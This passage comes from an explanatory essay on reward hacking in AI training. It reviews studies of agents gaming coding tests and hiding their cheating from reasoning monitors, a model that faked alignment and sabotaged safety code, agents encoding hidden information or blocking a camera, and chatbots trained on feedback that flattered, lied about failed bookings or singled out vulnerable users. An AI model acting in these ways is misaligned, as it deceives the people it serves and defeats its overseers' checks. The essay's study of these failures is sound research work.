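| Words associated with cheating in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features associated with cheating in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of cheating attempts that didn't mention it | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who watched only the first row would have thought the penalty was working, but the second row suggests that the model was cheating more than before. If that measure tracks the number of cheating attempts, silent attempts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). Nearly two thirds of the cheating attempts still mentioned the cheating at the end, so a monitor would have lost only part of its value. The 61% fall is in the use of certain words, so the number of attempts that admit to cheating may have fallen by a different amount.

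In a similar Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept writing about its shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout. This is a good reason to attribute the drop in the earlier run to the penalty and not to reward training in general. It is only one small run, but together with the OpenAI experiment, where the researchers applied the penalty on purpose, it makes a fairly strong case.

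A model's reasoning can be uninformative even when nobody penalises it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) trained models on questions that came with a hint to a wrong answer, and rewarded them for choosing that answer. The models followed the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time, even though mentioning them carried no penalty. Following a hint on a multiple-choice question takes no planning, while getting around a project's tests usually takes several steps, which may be why the coding agents wrote so much of it down. If later models can get around tests without writing out the steps, monitoring their reasoning will become less useful, even if nobody penalises it.

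### Misbehaviour beyond the tests

Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (November 2025) describes an experiment in which a model's bad behavior spread from coding tests to other areas. The researchers gave a pretrained model additional text describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with rewards on real coding tasks from Claude's production training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected.

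The researchers also gave the model a range of tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, and its behaviour on all of them got worse at about the time it learned to cheat. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. In another test, they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

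Training had reinforced the model's cheating, and its other behaviour changed along with it. Because none of that other behaviour, including the sabotage, had earned any reward in training, it is neither proxy exploitation in the sense used here nor superstition. One explanation is that, in the text from which the model first learned language, people who cheat when they know they shouldn't also tend to lie and do harm in other ways, so strengthening one of these behaviours may strengthen the rest.

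A remedy called inoculation prompting supports this explanation. In some runs, the researchers added an instruction to the training tasks that made cheating acceptable, for instance by explaining that it would help them find weaknesses in the tests. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards and the cheating were essentially the same as before, and the only change was whether cheating went against the instructions.

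Preventing the cheating, for example by fixing the vulnerable tasks, also prevented the other misbehavior. Ordinary safety training, which used chatbot-style conversations, was less successful. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in many coding tasks. This training was a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense, and it worked better when the researchers made it more varied.

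The experiment makes the problem look more likely than it is in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied descriptions of the cheats and chose the tasks that were easiest to cheat on. But the tasks were real ones that Anthropic had used, and public text already contains many descriptions of test-gaming. The result shows that rewarding cheats can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does. A model trained with inoculation still hasn't learned to solve the tasks it cheats on, and its developer still needs it to stop cheating when the instruction is gone.

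### Rewarding a step for its expected value

Some ways of gaming a test require preparation. Suppose an agent writes the tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets its reward if the program passes. It can get more reward by writing weak tests. Neither step looks like an attack on the grading system by itself, and training reinforces writing weak tests only because it credits that step with the later reward.

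Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed cutting this connection. Their method, which they describe in *MONA* (2025), is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step includes the rewards that come after it. Under MONA it is

credit for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or another model. The agent can still learn to take steps that help later, provided the overseer can see why they would. But it gets no extra reward if a step turns out to help in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

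In the table, the agent's program is equally good in both cases, and the approval scores are what a sensible overseer might give after reading the tests.

| Tests the agent writes | Program is right | Program passes | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Feeble | 50% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training favours weak tests, whereas MONA favours thorough ones because the program's later success doesn't affect the credit for writing them.

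Farquhar and colleagues ran a language-model experiment much like this example. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that its own faulty programs could pass, so the measured reward rose while the programs got worse. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs didn't get worse. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from its summaries, under a reward that favoured applicants of certain nationalities. Ordinary training led it to secretly encode the nationality in summaries that were supposed to leave it out. Under MONA it had no incentive to do this, because hiding a code in the summary earns no approval.

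The third experiment used a simple grid world, where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers based the approval on actual outcomes instead of a forecast, the agent blocked the camera again, because later results again determined its credit.

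MONA can stop an agent from learning good strategies as well as bad ones. If a programmer's best move is a strange-looking reorganisation of the code whose benefit appears 200 steps later, ordinary training can discover this from results. An agent trained with MONA will learn it only if the overseer recognises its value in advance. The agent's performance therefore depends on the overseer's foresight, and it may be worst on the tasks where developers most hope AI will surpass people. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for safety. Two-step tasks and a grid world don't show how large the loss would be on real software projects.

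The method also doesn't prevent cheats that take only one step. If the agent can alter the test results with a single command, training on immediate reward still encourages this. The *MONA* paper treats the method as trading a hard problem for an easier one, since an overseer is more likely to notice something wrong when judging one step at a time. But a step can be harder to judge than a final result. Liu and colleagues' critics ranked early actions in household tasks barely better than chance, and an overseer of a day-long coding task would have to judge thousands of actions.

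### How often current agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the 20 models it tested.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
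| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The definition of cheating in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is broad. It covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using. This was bad work but not an attempt to fool a test, so a model with a high cheating rate may be careless as well as inclined to game tests.

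Coding agents get a great deal of training on outcome rewards, and the best of them now cheat rarely in these scenarios, so such training doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating. We can't tell from the rates how the developers achieved this. They may have repaired their training tasks, added penalties for cheating, or trained the models separately to follow instructions. We also can't conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash learned to cheat from its rewards, because Gray Swan tests finished models and doesn't compare them with earlier versions from the same training run. Small differences in the rates mean little with 25 scenarios, since an agent that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%.

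A model's cheating rate can also change greatly without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which shared a record of their work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that it had been rejected.

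The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that rarely cheats when tested alone could therefore cheat often in a team, so a single rate is a poor measure of what its training has taught it.

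To learn that, researchers need to measure a behaviour repeatedly during training and work out which rewards made it more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework that separates the training pressures on a trait. Google's two runs, one with a penalty on the reasoning and one without, allowed a simple comparison of this kind.

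## Assistants rewarded for users' reactions

Advice can't be evaluated as quickly as a coding agent's repair, which can be tested within minutes, if imperfectly. Someone who asks an assistant which television to buy, or whether to confront a relative, finds out later whether the answer helped, and rarely reports back. Developers therefore often reward the assistant for the user's immediate reaction, such as a thumbs-up. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the assistant to give answers that the model scores highly.

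Rewarding an assistant for users' immediate reactions avoids the delay, but it can create a systematic mismatch between the reward and an answer's consequences, because people judge the answer before they see what it leads to. Training only on these reactions leaves out the later results entirely, whereas players of the beer game did receive theirs, though late.

Suppose 100 customers each have one firm requirement for a television, and a shop has a suitable set for 40 of them. An honest assistant tells each customer whether the shop has one. The 40 buy it and rate the assistant 5 out of 5, while the other 60 buy nothing and rate it 3. A second assistant tells everyone that the shop has what they need. All 100 buy a television and rate the assistant 5, but 60 later find that their set doesn't meet their requirement and would now rate the assistant 1. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the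 customer, no purchase 0 and an unsuitable purchase −1.

| | Honest assistant | Assistant that reassures everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating in the shop | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Average rating a month later | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Average value to the customer | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Training on ratings from the shop favours the second assistant, and collecting more ratings would only make its advantage clearer. Under the two-question test, the false assurance counts as proxy exploitation because dropping it would lower the ratings but leave customers better off.

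### Feedback after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a marketplace much like this one. A chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers, decided what to buy and judged which of two conversations had gone better. In ordinary training, the larger model judged the conversations straight after the decision. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, it first learned from a simulated outcome whether the product met the customer's requirement.

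The researchers scored value as in the example above, except that a suitable purchase earned less than 1 if a cheaper product was also suitable. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO. Both scores range from −1 to 1.

| When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the decision | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
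| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, users' satisfaction rose during training while value fell. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Liang and colleagues then tested a different model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product.

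| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for a developer who relies on immediate ratings, because people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they saw the outcome.

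The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so exaggeration can't improve it. This is why even a fairly inaccurate simulator helped. A simulator with systematic errors could still train the chatbot to give bad advice, for instance if it wrongly predicted that all cheap televisions break.

Liang and colleagues also prove that the error from stopping the simulation early shrinks exponentially with its length, provided that later consequences count for steadily less. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, simulating 20 steps leaves out at most 11% of the largest possible difference in value. The proof holds only if the simulated steps are right. That is easy to achieve in a marketplace, where one fact about a product settles whether the advice was good, but no such fact settles whether someone should change jobs. In the study with people, those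 who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they couldn't use their second rating to penalise a chatbot that had wrongly put them off a suitable product.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied how immediate feedback affects a chatbot's language in the same kind of marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top rating, but the chatbot also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Checking only for false statements would miss some of this misleading language.

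### Targeting the users who can be influenced

Some users reward bad advice more readily than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early experiment on what a model learns from a mix of both kinds of user. They trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they collected conversations, gave the best a thumbs-up and the worst a thumbs-down, and trained the assistant on those labels.

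The assistant talked with people about personal problems, booked travel, advised on risky choices and answered political questions. When bad behaviour could get positive feedback from every simulated user, the assistant began behaving badly within a few rounds. In the travel task, for example, the booking system always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would discover the lie later, after their thumbs-up had already reinforced it.

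In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then reduced to 2% the share of users who rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Such a small group is enough because, if 98 users reward sound advice and penalise encouragement while two do the opposite, a model that can tell them apart earns the most reward by encouraging only those two.

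| What the assistant does | Reward from each of the 98 | Reward from each of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | +1 | −1 | 0.96 |
| Encourages everyone | −1 | +1 | −0.96 |
| Encourages only the two | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |

Feedback from the 98 users doesn't protect the two, because it only discourages the assistant from encouraging the 98. The assistant needs some clue to which group a user is in. In the main experiment, each user's description included one, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

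When only 2% of users were open to influence, the trained assistant scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the assistant from lying about bookings. However, the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the second model was less likely to catch.

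Williams and colleagues had no real users, and they wrote the scenarios so that harmful behaviour would earn reward. Their results show that a model can learn to target people when the feedback allows it. The study didn't measure how many real users give such feedback.

### More convincing, but perhaps not because of RLHF

Another 2024 experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues), used human judges. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correctness barely changed during training, but the judges' approval rose.

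| Task and reward in training | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preference model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, model of judgments on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model backed its wrong answers with invented evidence that people found more persuasive, and its wrong programs often passed the tests that the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

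A later attempt to reproduce the experiment in the first row casts doubt on how much it reveals about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and Carroll had co-led the experiment with simulated users. But they found that the code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answers to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the stories at all.

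When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They then cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but not why its accuracy fell in the original set-up.

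Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and said they had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. If neither the model nor its judge can tell which answer is right, training can only make answers more persuasive. That may happen on very hard questions, but the experiment is weak evidence that it happens in RLHF generally. The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people.

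### Reactions from real users

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

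OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released the update. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates and preferences between answers, which had the same weakness as the new reward, so it was a poor way to detect sycophancy.

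OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't be isolated, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. More broadly, the 2026 paper *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that most evaluations map where sycophancy appears without identifying its cause.

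Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a cleaner comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a model to predict which responses users would mark with a heart, and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts.

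| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase meant about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Users often gave a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes turn after turn to a user who hadn't left. Goodbyes mostly accompanied good conversations rather than causing them, much as neat handwriting accompanied success among the mentored employees. Han and colleagues call the model's habit reward hacking. Their trial doesn't show whether the extra goodbyes led real users to give more hearts or only raised the predicted number.

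Later feedback could correct some of these errors, but only if users discover that the advice was bad. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in fewer than one in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

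In about 50 cases, users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many soon regretted it. In about 50 others, users had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and often acted on them. Most of these users still held the beliefs. Asking for a second rating a month later might catch the regretted messages, but users in the second group would probably give another thumbs-up.

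### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

A reward for style can also have unintended effects. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

Many of the mentions of "goblin" came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them.

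OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. For example, if mentions tripled from 30 to 90 per 10,000 answers with the instructions, they might triple from 1 to 3 per 10,000 without them. So the habit could spread everywhere and still be concentrated in the Nerdy personality.

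Reusing the model's answers as training data probably helped its habit of mentioning creatures to last. In supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a model to imitate selected answers from earlier models. OpenAI found many references to goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were relevant.

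The two-question test gives different results in the two settings. With the Nerdy instructions, removing a mention of a goblin from an answer would tend to lower the measured reward. If the answer would be just as good without it, the mention is proxy exploitation. An occasional goblin may be the playfulness that OpenAI wanted, so the term fits best when the model keeps mentioning goblins for no reason.

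Without the instructions, the Nerdy reward didn't apply, so removing a goblin from an answer would probably change neither its reward nor its quality. That puts the habit in the same cell of the table as superstition, but it arose differently. Skinner thought that food had followed a pigeon's movements by chance, whereas the Nerdy reward consistently favoured goblins in one setting. The habit then carried over to other settings, where imitation may have strengthened it.

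The goblins spread beyond the setting where they were rewarded, whereas the assistant trained by Williams and colleagues gave harmful advice to only 2% of users. A likely reason is that the other 98% penalised that advice, while OpenAI doesn't mention any reward that penalised goblins elsewhere. Training does little to confine a behaviour to the setting where it is rewarded if nothing penalises it in other settings.

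OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (reprinted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and restore the habit.
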